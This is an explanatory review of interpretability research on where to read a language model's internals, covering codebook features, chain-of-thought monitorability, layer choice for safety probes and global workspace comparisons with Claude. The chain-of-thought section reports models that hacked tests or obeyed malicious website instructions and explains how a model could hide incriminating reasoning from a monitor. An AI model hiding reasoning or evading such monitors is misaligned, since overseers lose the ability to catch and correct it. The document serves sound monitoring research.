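This seems a good explanation of the earlier result, though Krojer and colleagues didn't test the same model. They found readable vectors with linear connectors and with an image encoder trained only on images, so neither feature of Schwettmann and colleagues' model can easily explain the failure. The choice of language model might explain part of it. Comparison with word embeddings worked for 34% to 62% of the vectors in models built on OLMo, but for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2.

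The 68% should be read with caution because GPT-5 accepted words that fitted something elsewhere in the picture, and the stored words all came from picture captions, which makes them more likely than words from the whole vocabulary to match a photograph by chance. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of captions may influence the judgements. Two of the larger models they tested reached only 33% to 35%. Krojer and colleagues also haven't tested whether the meanings they recover affect the model's output, whereas the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues removed clearly did.

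Image vectors were not noticeably easier to interpret at the connector than several layers later. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, between 60% and 85% of image vectors were interpretable at almost every layer, including the first. An auditor who wants to know what the language model received from a picture should still read the connector, because all of that information is there.

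### Channels made of discrete codes

Both the workspace and the connector carry continuous vectors, which can hold information in their exact values. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, made the channels discrete. They gave each channel a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors called codes. At every step, the network finds the k codes most similar to the activation vector a and passes on their sum instead:

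a → c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

A code is either present or absent, so it can't carry extra information in the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, as a soft concept can. The capacity of a channel is the number of bits needed to say which k codes out of C are present:

log₂ (C choose k)

Specifying which k of 10,000 codes are used takes 14 bits for k = 1, 91 bits for k = 8 and 804 bits for k = 100. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,384 bits.

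Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to already trained transformers and then continued the training. In the two language models they examined most closely, every attention head had its own codebook with k = 8. Attention is the only route between positions in a transformer, so everything one position receives from another passes through codes. Each head is a narrow channel, carrying at most about 91 bits to a position. But the larger model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a position can receive up to 384 × 91 ≈ 35,000 bits in total, which is a lot for someone to read.

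The MLP layers of those two models had no codebooks, and Tamkin and colleagues left the residual stream continuous to keep the networks trainable. The model can therefore compute something new at a position from the information received there, and the result won't appear in a code unless a head later passes it on.

The cost in accuracy depended on where the codebooks went and how many codes each could use. These are the percentages of tokens that different versions of the larger model, which has 410 million parameters, predicted correctly on Wikipedia text:

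| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.5 |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 64 | 48.4 |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 8 | 46.7 |
| Codebooks on MLP layers, k = 100 | 42.5 |
| Smaller model (160 million parameters), no codebooks | 46.8 |

The version that Tamkin and colleagues examined was no more accurate than an ordinary model less than half its size. They call the loss modest, but it seems large for a company competing on performance. Splitting each MLP layer's activations into 16 groups with separate codebooks raised that version's accuracy from 42.5% to 48.5%. The codebooks halved the larger model's speed, even with a fast method for finding the nearest codes.

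To find out what the codes represent, Tamkin and colleagues used an artificial language whose hidden structure they knew. A machine moved at random between 100 states, using only a fixed set of permitted moves, and wrote each state as two digits. The transformer saw only the digits. In its later MLP layers, some codes appeared only when the machine was in a particular state. These codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. The layers had 128 neurons but distinguished several hundred combinations of a state and the digit after it, so the codes had separated features that the neurons held in superposition.

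The codes also causally affect the network's predictions. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. Doing this in just one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, so the network evidently stores the state in several places. An auditor who monitors a single codebook could therefore miss a change in the others.

These results come from the version with the tightest channels, which allowed one code at a time (k = 1) on both attention heads and MLP layers. Only 63.7% of the moves it generated were permitted, compared with 96.8% for the original network. Raising k to 128 increased this to 95.8%, but the researchers didn't report whether the states were as easy to read at that setting. The trade-off between accuracy and legibility may therefore be worse than either result alone suggests.

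In the two language models, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, for names beginning with "B" and for topics such as football. Activating the football codes raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to as much as 95%. Codes classified simple features of text with over 30% higher precision than the best single neurons. However, the researchers chose codes that already looked interpretable, and a linear probe would be a stronger baseline than a single neuron. Some codes are hard to interpret from their examples. One that seemed to represent fighting appeared on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at nearby words and uses it later.

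### Written reasoning

Language models already have one discrete channel, made of codes that people can read. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce it one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A thousand tokens can carry about 16,600 bits, roughly as much as one vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each.

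Attention lets later positions read activations that the model stored at earlier ones, so the text is not the only route for information between them. A model could write a harmless sentence while those activations carry a different conclusion forward. However, each layer can read only what lower layers have produced, so information in stored activations can move to later positions but never to lower layers.

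In a three-layer model, layer 3 at a later position can read a result that layer 2 produced at an earlier one. Layers 1 and 2 can't use that result unless the model outputs it as text, because the output token then enters at layer 1 and passes through all the layers again. In general, no path that avoids the text can be longer than one pass through the layers. If each layer of a 50-layer model completes one step of reasoning, a chain of 120 steps has to go through the text at least twice.

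Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for monitoring written reasoning on this restriction. They argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand that text by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture. That people can read the text is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human language and tend to keep using words with their ordinary meanings, though nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using tokens as a private code.

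Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the need to reason in writing from the tendency to do so. Models often write out reasoning they could have done internally, which can let a monitor catch bad behaviour. For example, models that exploited flaws in a test or followed malicious instructions on a website have written "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". But a model that doesn't need the text could stop writing such remarks, especially if training rewards it for reasoning that looks harmless. Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each.

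Even when a model must write out some of its reasoning to do a task, a monitor sees only part of that reasoning. The incriminating part might fit within a single pass while the text contains the rest. Some harmful actions may not need long reasoning, and this will be true of more actions as models become able to do more in one pass. A clean chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence of good behaviour on a task that the model can't do without writing.

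*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the text's legibility and coverage separately. Coverage is similar to completeness for a layer. A chain of thought can be legible but have poor coverage if it leaves out the reason for an action. Korbak and colleagues also suggest testing for causal use by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the written reasoning may contribute little to the answer.

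Developers can weaken the channel unintentionally. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the text drift from readable English, and training on the text itself might make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's.

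Changes to the architecture can also make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so a 50-layer model that loops four times could take 200 sequential steps between tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra had alarmed several AI safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Other researchers have built models that reason over many steps in continuous vectors, without words in between. A monitor for such a model would have to read activations instead of text.

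## Which layers of a transformer read best

A monitor that reads activations instead of text has to read them at some layer. The narrow layer is the obvious choice in a network with a bottleneck, but a transformer has no such layer.

### Every depth is equally wide

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A text of 20 tokens therefore occupies 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers after every layer. Some components, such as single attention heads, are narrower, but the residual stream carries its contents past them, as the shortcut does in a ResNet block.

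The residual stream at a given depth contains everything the later layers receive only if it is read at every token position. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Mozart's home country is", the activations at "Mozart" after layer 10 might represent Austria, while those at "is", where the model will produce its answer, contain nothing about it. If an attention head in layer 15 then copies that information to "is", someone who read only the last position at layer 10 would have missed it.

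The output of the last layer is the one exception. No attention follows it, so the 4,096 numbers at the last position determine the next token on their own. They are a cut for that token only, since later tokens also depend on activations stored at the other positions.

If the reader covers all positions, completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one depth to another. By the data processing inequality, the early layers hold at least as much information about the text as the later ones. Depth can only change how much of that information a probe can use.

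### The middle beats the end on text tasks

In Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, the classes became easier to read from layer to layer, all the way to the output. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a different pattern in language models. They tested every layer's activations as representations of text on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. Their models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which uses the context on both sides of each token; and Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention.

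In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), had found a gain of at least 2% in three language models.

Some intermediate layer could beat the last one by chance, though. If a network had 24 equally good layers whose scores differed only by luck, one of the other 23 would outscore the last on 96% of tasks. The average score over all 32 tasks is better evidence, because luck mostly cancels out, and it was also higher at mid-depth than at the end.

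Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training objective, which for most of these models is predicting the next token. To see whether this depends on language, they also tested five image transformers on ImageNet. In four of them, accuracy rose up to the final layers. The fifth, AIM, learned to predict the next patch of an image from the patches before it, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. This suggests that next-item prediction causes the earlier peak, but AIM was the only image model tested that was trained this way.

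### What the fall in entropy measures

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured how spread out the activations are. Let Z be a table with one row of activations per token. They compute

K = ZZᵀ

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. Each is the part of the activations' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and pᵢ is that part as a fraction of the total. S, called matrix-based entropy, is zero if all the activations lie along one line and largest if they spread evenly over many directions.

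Skean and colleagues mostly applied this to the tokens of a single text, which gives the prompt entropy. In Pythia, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The fall was deeper in larger versions of Pythia, up to 1 billion parameters, and developed gradually during training. Text with many repeated tokens lowered the middle layers' entropy further. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

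They call the fall an information bottleneck and argue that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters. (One of them, Shwartz-Ziv, had proposed with Tishby that training compresses hidden layers.) *Does Representation Matter?* provides some support for this, reporting a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of Llama 3's intermediate layers and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

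But some of Skean and colleagues' own results fit the explanation poorly. Mamba's middle layers beat its last layer without a pronounced fall in entropy. In one Pythia model, three other measures were especially closely related to task performance, including how sharply the path through successive tokens' activations turns. Of two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had adapted for tasks like these, one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower.

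Low entropy also doesn't mean that information is missing. If four tokens have activations of length 1 in four perpendicular directions, the four eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is 2 bits. Adding the same vector, of length 10 and perpendicular to all four, to every activation raises the largest eigenvalue to 401 out of a total of 404, and the entropy drops below 0.1 bits. Yet the activations are exactly as far apart as before, and a linear probe can distinguish them just as well.

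Something like this could be happening in Pythia. Skean and colleagues measured entropy inside each layer and found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and MLP components, with the large drop appearing after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. They interpret this as the stream filtering out noise. But a large component that persists in the stream and is shared by all tokens would produce the same pattern, and entropy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

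### A rise in dimension at similar depths

Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point among its neighbours. A coiled wire occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

Their estimator compares distances between neighbouring data points to find the most likely number of dimensions, d. The number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to rᵈ, so reaching twice as many neighbours requires a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

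Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and recorded the activations at the last token. In all five models, the intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, but it rose to a distinct peak in some layers. In four models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words, and in Pythia it developed only during training.

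They then trained small probes on each layer. Accuracy on two surface tasks, predicting a sentence's length and whether it contained a given word, fell as the dimension rose. Three other tasks tested grammar and meaning, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped or whether one word didn't fit the sentence. Accuracy on these was generally at or near its highest in the layers where the dimension peaked. The same was true of linear classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews.

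Probes for grammar and meaning mostly stayed accurate after the peak, so the peak shows where these properties first become easy to read, and later layers can be about as good. The word-content probe improved again after the peak, probably because later layers help produce the output word. The best depth therefore depends on the property and the model, since a probe a third of the way through OPT would come well before its peak.

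Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the model's average next-token surprisal was 0.65. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five models and three text collections. They say that showing a causal role for the peak would require removing layers or constraining their dimension.

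### Whether the two findings conflict

One study found compression in the middle layers and the other found expansion. Both results can be true, because they describe different sets of activations:

| | Prompt entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Activations compared | All tokens of one text | Last tokens of many texts |
| Sensitive to | Directions with the greatest total length | Distances between near neighbours |
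| Change in the middle layers | Falls in Pythia | Rises in all five models |
| Effect of adding one large vector to every activation | Can fall almost to zero | None |

The tokens within each text could move towards a common direction while the last tokens of different texts start to differ in more ways. The last row of the table shows that entropy and intrinsic dimension can diverge even when measured on the same activations. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the intrinsic dimension stays the same no matter how far the entropy falls.

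Cheng and colleagues' finding conflicts with an older result. In a preliminary analysis of one language model, Valeriani and colleagues placed the crucial processing of meaning in the valley after the first peak. They averaged the activations over all tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. Cheng and colleagues think these choices may partly explain the difference, and they leave open when expansion helps and when compression does.

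Experiments on image classifiers give another reason not to assume that a compressed layer is a good place to read. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) counted the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance in a layer's output and divided by the layer's width. In some networks, this ratio was very low across long runs of layers. Probes on these layers were about as accurate as the whole network, but they hardly improved from one layer to the next. The layers were mostly passing along a result that earlier layers had already computed, so they were easy to read but would reveal little about how the network reached its answer.

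Entropy and intrinsic dimension describe the overall shape of a layer's activations, so they don't show what any particular direction within the layer represents. Neither measure identifies a bottleneck in the sense of a place that information must pass through.

### Heads that carry information together

Another reason to look at the middle layers comes from how attention heads work together. It depends on a distinction between kinds of information. If S₁ and S₂ are two sources and T is what one wants to know,

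I(S₁, S₂; T) = redundant + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + synergistic

Information is redundant when either source alone provides it, such as the temperature shown by two thermometers side by side. It is synergistic when you need both sources to get it, such as whether two fair coins match.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of this decomposition for quantities that change over time. They had models write 100 tokens in response to six kinds of prompts and recorded the overall size of each attention head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergy and redundancy persisted over time. They then averaged each quantity over all the pairs that included a given head. Finally, they ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other.

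In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern in its experts, the alternative subnetworks it switches between. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

The team also tested whether models depend on the synergistic heads. Switching heads off in order of synergy changed the output more than switching them off in random order. Noise added to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than noise added to random heads, and noise added to redundant heads lowered it least. In a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning that updated only the more synergistic half of the heads improved MATH accuracy more than updating the redundant half or a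 random half. Ordinary training on worked solutions showed no such difference between the halves.

This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't establish that synergy is the reason. The random heads came from the whole network, while the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle, so depth could explain some of the effect. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which removing late layers did less harm than removing earlier ones. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

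The findings also don't show that the middle layers are legible. The size of a head's output is one number per token, which indicates how active the head is but not what it contributes. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that the calculation uses pairs of heads because a decomposition over all heads at once would be intractable. It therefore omits any synergy that requires three or more heads.

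If anything, synergy makes components harder to read. In the two-coin example, even a linear probe on both coins can't detect whether they match. Someone reading the middle layers would do better to probe the residual stream, where the heads' contributions are added together, and hope that some layer has already computed the combination and stored it in a simple form.

### Choosing a layer for a monitor

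The benchmarks so far concern properties of a text, but a safety monitor usually has to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is producing a harmful answer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compared a single layer with all layers together on this kind of task.

Six models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Linear probes then learned to predict the label from the monitored model's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. The single layer probed was 80% of the way through the network, which is the 26th of 32 layers in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

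The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random unsafe answer above a random safe one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Probe | Activations | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One layer | 96.5 | 88.6 |
| Linear | All layers | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Small nonlinear | One layer | 92.5 | 83.5 |
| Small nonlinear | All layers | 84.7 | 72.9 |

The extra layers made no clear difference to the linear probe. They added many more inputs but apparently little that the probe could use. The nonlinear probe did much better on the single layer than with the extra layers, but still worse than the linear probe on the single layer.

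Overfitting is a likely reason. A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 gives the all-layer probe 131,072 inputs, so the nonlinear probe, with 64 hidden units, has over 8 million weights in its first layer. Bakker and Louizos trained it on 600 examples. They suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation (stronger or weaker penalties on the weights), but they didn't isolate the cause.

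The result was similar on multiple-choice questions, where the probe had to predict the correct answer from the activations just before the model replied. The probe scored within about a point whether it used one layer at 80% depth or all layers. Using all layers mainly helped compared with using a single shallow layer. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises during the peak and then stays high, since 80% depth is past the peak in all five of their models.

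A probe that scores well can still be a poor monitor. On the safety datasets, Bakker and Louizos also set the threshold so that the single-layer linear probe wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers. It then caught 86% of the unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 69% on Toxic-chat. The labels come from Llama Guard, so the probe would also learn that model's mistakes.

Choosing a layer becomes harder when a monitor has to work on more than one model. A probe for one model is useless on another that stores the same features along different directions, and the two models may also differ in width and number of layers. Bakker and Louizos therefore describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred reference texts, which they call anchors:

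r(x) = \[angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))\]

Here h(x) is the activation for the text being monitored, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. With 600 anchors, a model of any width gives a list of 600 numbers, and each position refers to the same anchor in every model. A probe trained on one model's lists can then run on another's.

In their main version, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. They compared this with using anchors at a single depth, which they chose using validation data. When they moved probes between models, the two versions tied at 86.4 on BeaverTails. The all-layer version scored higher on Toxic-chat (83.6 to 82.0), and the single-layer version scored higher at predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct (78.5 to 78.0).

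The anchors seem to matter more than the number of layers. On the mathematics task, with training and testing on the same model, an ordinary linear probe at 80% depth scored 77.9, anchors on that single layer scored 81.6, and anchors on all layers scored 81.8. Bakker and Louizos join the layers without rescaling them, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angles. The all-layer version may therefore depend on fewer layers than it appears to.

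A probe trained on one model may also fail on another, even when the property can be read in both. On the mathematics task, probes trained on other models scored close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 78.

An ensemble of probes on several layers is an alternative to giving one probe input from all layers. Bakker and Louizos cite another 2026 study, by Nordby and colleagues, that reports a benefit from such an ensemble. Each probe in an ensemble can be small, which might avoid the overfitting that a single large probe risks.

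### Why the best layer looks better than it is

The simplest way to choose a layer is to test a probe on every layer and report the best score. This score will usually be too high, because picking the highest score favors layers that did well partly by chance.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 90%. On a test set of 200 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score about 94% on average, even though no layer is better than any other. In practice, neighbouring layers contain much the same information, and probes on them make many of the same mistakes, so the best score is inflated by less. With only five independent scores, the best would average about 92.5%.

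To pick a layer and score it fairly, researchers can divide the data into three parts. They fit the probes on the training set, pick the layer using the validation set, and score that layer once on the test set. They may still pick a poor layer, but luck in the validation set won't inflate the reported score.

Bakker and Louizos mostly follow this rule. When they moved single-layer probes between models, choosing the depth on validation data instead of fixing it at 80% raised the score from 85.1 to 86.4 on BeaverTails and from 80.4 to 82.0 on Toxic-chat. They also report the score at the depth that did best on the test data, which they label as a diagnostic that can't be used in deployment. The depth chosen on validation data often scored lower. Part of that gap reflects better depths that validation missed and part is luck on the test data, but the scores don't show how much is due to each.

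They call their 80% baseline prespecified, but they base the choice on charts that plot test scores by depth. If those scores influenced the choice, the single-layer results in the table above are inflated, though probably only slightly, because they used one depth for all the models and datasets. That leaves less room for luck than choosing a layer separately for each.

Small numbers of unsafe answers make the problem worse. Each safety test set had 200 answers per model. On BeaverTails, five of the six models gave unsafe answers only 2.0% to 6.6% of the time, or about 4 to 13 per test set, so misjudging one more of them can noticeably change a probe's score. Averaging over six models and three random splits helps, but a difference of 0.4 points between one layer and all layers is still too small to mean much. Someone choosing a layer for a single model would have even less evidence.

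A validation set also protects only against chance results, and only on data similar to its own. When Bakker and Louizos trained the ordinary single-layer probe on BeaverTails and tested it on Toxic-chat, it scored 72.7, compared with 88.6 for a probe trained on Toxic-chat. A probe trained on Toxic-chat scored 83.9 on BeaverTails, compared with 96.5 for one trained on BeaverTails. These losses of 13 to 16 points are far larger than any difference between using a single layer and using all layers with a linear probe, so someone building a monitor would probably gain more from collecting training examples that resemble real use than from searching for a better layer.

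## How far the comparison with the brain goes

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers use a theory about the human brain to describe what they found in Claude, the company's language model. They use the Jacobian lens to find directions that make Claude more likely, on average, to say particular words now or later. Activations built from a few of these directions at once make up what they call the J-space. They argue that the J-space does for Claude much of what a "global workspace" does for a person. If they are right, research on the brain might suggest what to expect in the J-space and what will be missing from it.

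### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. The brain does many things at once, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping the body upright, and people are unaware of most of them. In Baars's theory, specialised processors do this work in parallel and a shared workspace connects them. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) distinguishes the uptake stage, when some of the processors' information enters the workspace, from the broadcast stage, when that information goes out to many processors at once.

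Suppose you are talking to a friend in the street and a car horn sounds. Once the sound enters the workspace, the processors for speech, eye movements and walking can all use it, so you can mention the horn, look for the car or decide not to cross. But the workspace can hold only a little at a time, and while the horn occupies it you may lose track of what your friend is saying.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache set out a version based on neurons in 2001, drawing on work with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In their account, the workspace is a network of cells with long fibres that link distant parts of the brain. These cells are densest in the prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain) and a few other regions.

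The theory is about access, meaning which information a person can report, reason with and act on. Researchers can look for the same function in a language model without deciding whether the model experiences anything. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long reduce the theory to four conditions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of outside responses that Anthropic invited in 2026:

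- Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that work in parallel.
- Bottleneck: these subsystems connect to a workspace with limited capacity, so information has to compete for entry.
- Global broadcast: every module receives what is in the workspace.
- Selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace holds now, so the system can work through a complex task in steps.

### The four conditions in a language model

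It is unclear whether language models have modules. Goyal and colleagues designed modules into the networks they built around a shared workspace, but the Anthropic researchers say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules with specific functions. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits, some simple and some sophisticated, integrated to varying degrees.

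Whether a model has a bottleneck depends on whether one looks at its architecture or at what training produced. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint that predates the J-space study, judged models by their architecture and treated the residual stream as the candidate workspace. It rated the evidence for a capacity limit as weak, because nothing in a transformer restricts how many items can enter the stream. The J-space is a better candidate, since only about 25 of its directions are meaningfully active at once. But the lens finds only concepts with one-token names. A model might have a separate direction for "sheepdog" that the lens misses, so Butlin and colleagues think the figure could underestimate the true capacity.

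A model might also not need a bottleneck. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that a high-capacity AI system could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. An auditor might then find no small part of the network to read, even if the system reasoned flexibly.

The evidence for broadcast is that later layers respond unusually strongly to J-space directions, and that some attention heads seem to specialise in copying these directions between positions. The method could account for part of this, because the lens picks out directions with large average effects on later output, and one would expect such directions to influence much of the network. Butlin and colleagues add that the attention-head scores are averages, and that the heads might copy only parts of the J-space. It is also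 uncertain what broadcasting to all modules would mean in a system without clear modules.

Selection has some support. When Claude works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens shows 17, then 21, 42 and 49 at successive depths, so later contents seem to follow from earlier ones. But the Anthropic researchers haven't identified the mechanism by which a representation enters the J-space.

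Butlin and colleagues conclude that there is strong evidence for a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They see signs, but no proof, that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms for entry and use. The claim that the model has a workspace meeting all four conditions would be stronger.

If unrelated mechanisms make the steps of a sum and the ideas for a story accessible, finding sums in the J-space gives someone reading activations little reason to expect a model's plans to appear there too. They would have more reason to expect this if the same mechanism made both accessible.

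### Dehaene and Naccache's comparison

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the J-space study a landmark. They aren't neutral, since they helped develop global workspace theory and exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic. But they list differences as well as parallels.

They accept that Claude can report what is in the J-space, that the J-space has limited capacity, and that many circuits read from it and write to it. The same representation can serve many tasks. Deliberate reasoning depends on the J-space, while routine processing mostly happens outside it, much like the division they found between conscious and unconscious processing in people. Reportability is the weakest evidence among these parallels, because the researchers designed the lens to find things Claude could say.

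The first difference Dehaene and Naccache list is ignition. When a person becomes aware of a picture or a sound, activity across much of the brain jumps to a strong, sustained state about a quarter of a second after the stimulus begins. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness produces a small wave of activity that soon fades. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes produces one result and sometimes the other, with little in between. They wrote in their first draft that the J-space study hadn't shown anything like this, and suggested experiments that could.

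Capacity is another difference. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, far fewer than the J-space's 25. But several J-space directions often describe one thing, and later tests with unrelated words found that it could hold about six across all the layers involved. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate items.

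The theory also predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons. Claude has no such units, because J-space directions run through the same neurons that carry everything else. Researchers who want to read the J-space therefore have to separate overlapping directions instead of recording from dedicated units. The brain may differ less from Claude than the theory predicts, since recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaques hint at overlapping codes there too.

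Loops between brain regions keep the contents of the human workspace active, but a transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache mention two partial substitutes, the sequence of layers and the feeding of each new token back into the model.

Attention makes the difference larger, because the J-space doesn't have to keep information active if later positions can retrieve it. The Anthropic researchers therefore expect its contents to change more abruptly from token to token than a person's thoughts do.

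### A test with mixed country names

The Anthropic researchers then tested for something like ignition by giving Claude ambiguous words. If e_A is the embedding of one country's name and e_B that of another, they replaced the name in a sentence with the mixture

(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The researchers used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixed name. For each combination of pair and sentence, they increased α gradually from 0, where the word is country B, to 1, where it is country A.

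At every layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for B towards its value for A. If h(α) is the activation at the mixed word, this share is

s(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for a pure B and 1 for a pure A. In early layers it was roughly proportional to the mixture, so a word that was 30% A produced an activation about 30% of the way from B to A. From about 38% of the way through the network, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α.

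The measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, which makes it a useful check. The researchers use the name "workspace layers" for the range of layers in which the J-space seems to act as a workspace. They had already placed the start of this range at about 38% depth, but they had used statistics from the lens to do so. The lens might simply have failed to read the earlier layers. The new result suggests that something does change in the model at around that depth. (The measurements came from 25 evenly spaced layers, so the figure is accurate only to within about four percentage points.)

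They also looked at individual sentences, using the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, the J-space part of the activation had mostly settled on one country or the other, while the rest was often still in between. In deeper layers, both parts had settled.

This looks like the all-or-none response that the theory predicts, and Dehaene and Naccache updated their commentary to include it. But ordinary processing could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of several stages slightly exaggerates whichever country is ahead, turning a share s into

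s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

In three mild steps, a share of 0.6 rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, while a share of 0.4 falls to 0.04, so two similar mixtures end up at opposite extremes without any sudden jump. The measured change was also spread over layers, since the range of α over which the share went from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth. In normal use, Claude never receives half of one country's name mixed with half of another's, so it may be treating an unfamiliar vector as the nearest familiar word.

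The effect is also not specific to the J-space. The rest of the activation made the same switch, slightly less sharply and slightly later. The Anthropic researchers cite earlier work by Janiak and others, which found that activations in middle layers stay stable as the input changes gradually and then jump at a boundary.

The test also differs from the one Dehaene and Naccache called decisive. They proposed showing a model the same image at different contrasts, to see whether faint images leave the J-space empty while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast. Mixed country names always produce a strong signal, and one of the two countries wins. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude processes some inputs that are too weak to enter the J-space.

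It also isn't clear how general the boundary is across models. In the commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Its middle layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands, with less distinct edges than Claude's. He didn't report repeating the test with mixed names.

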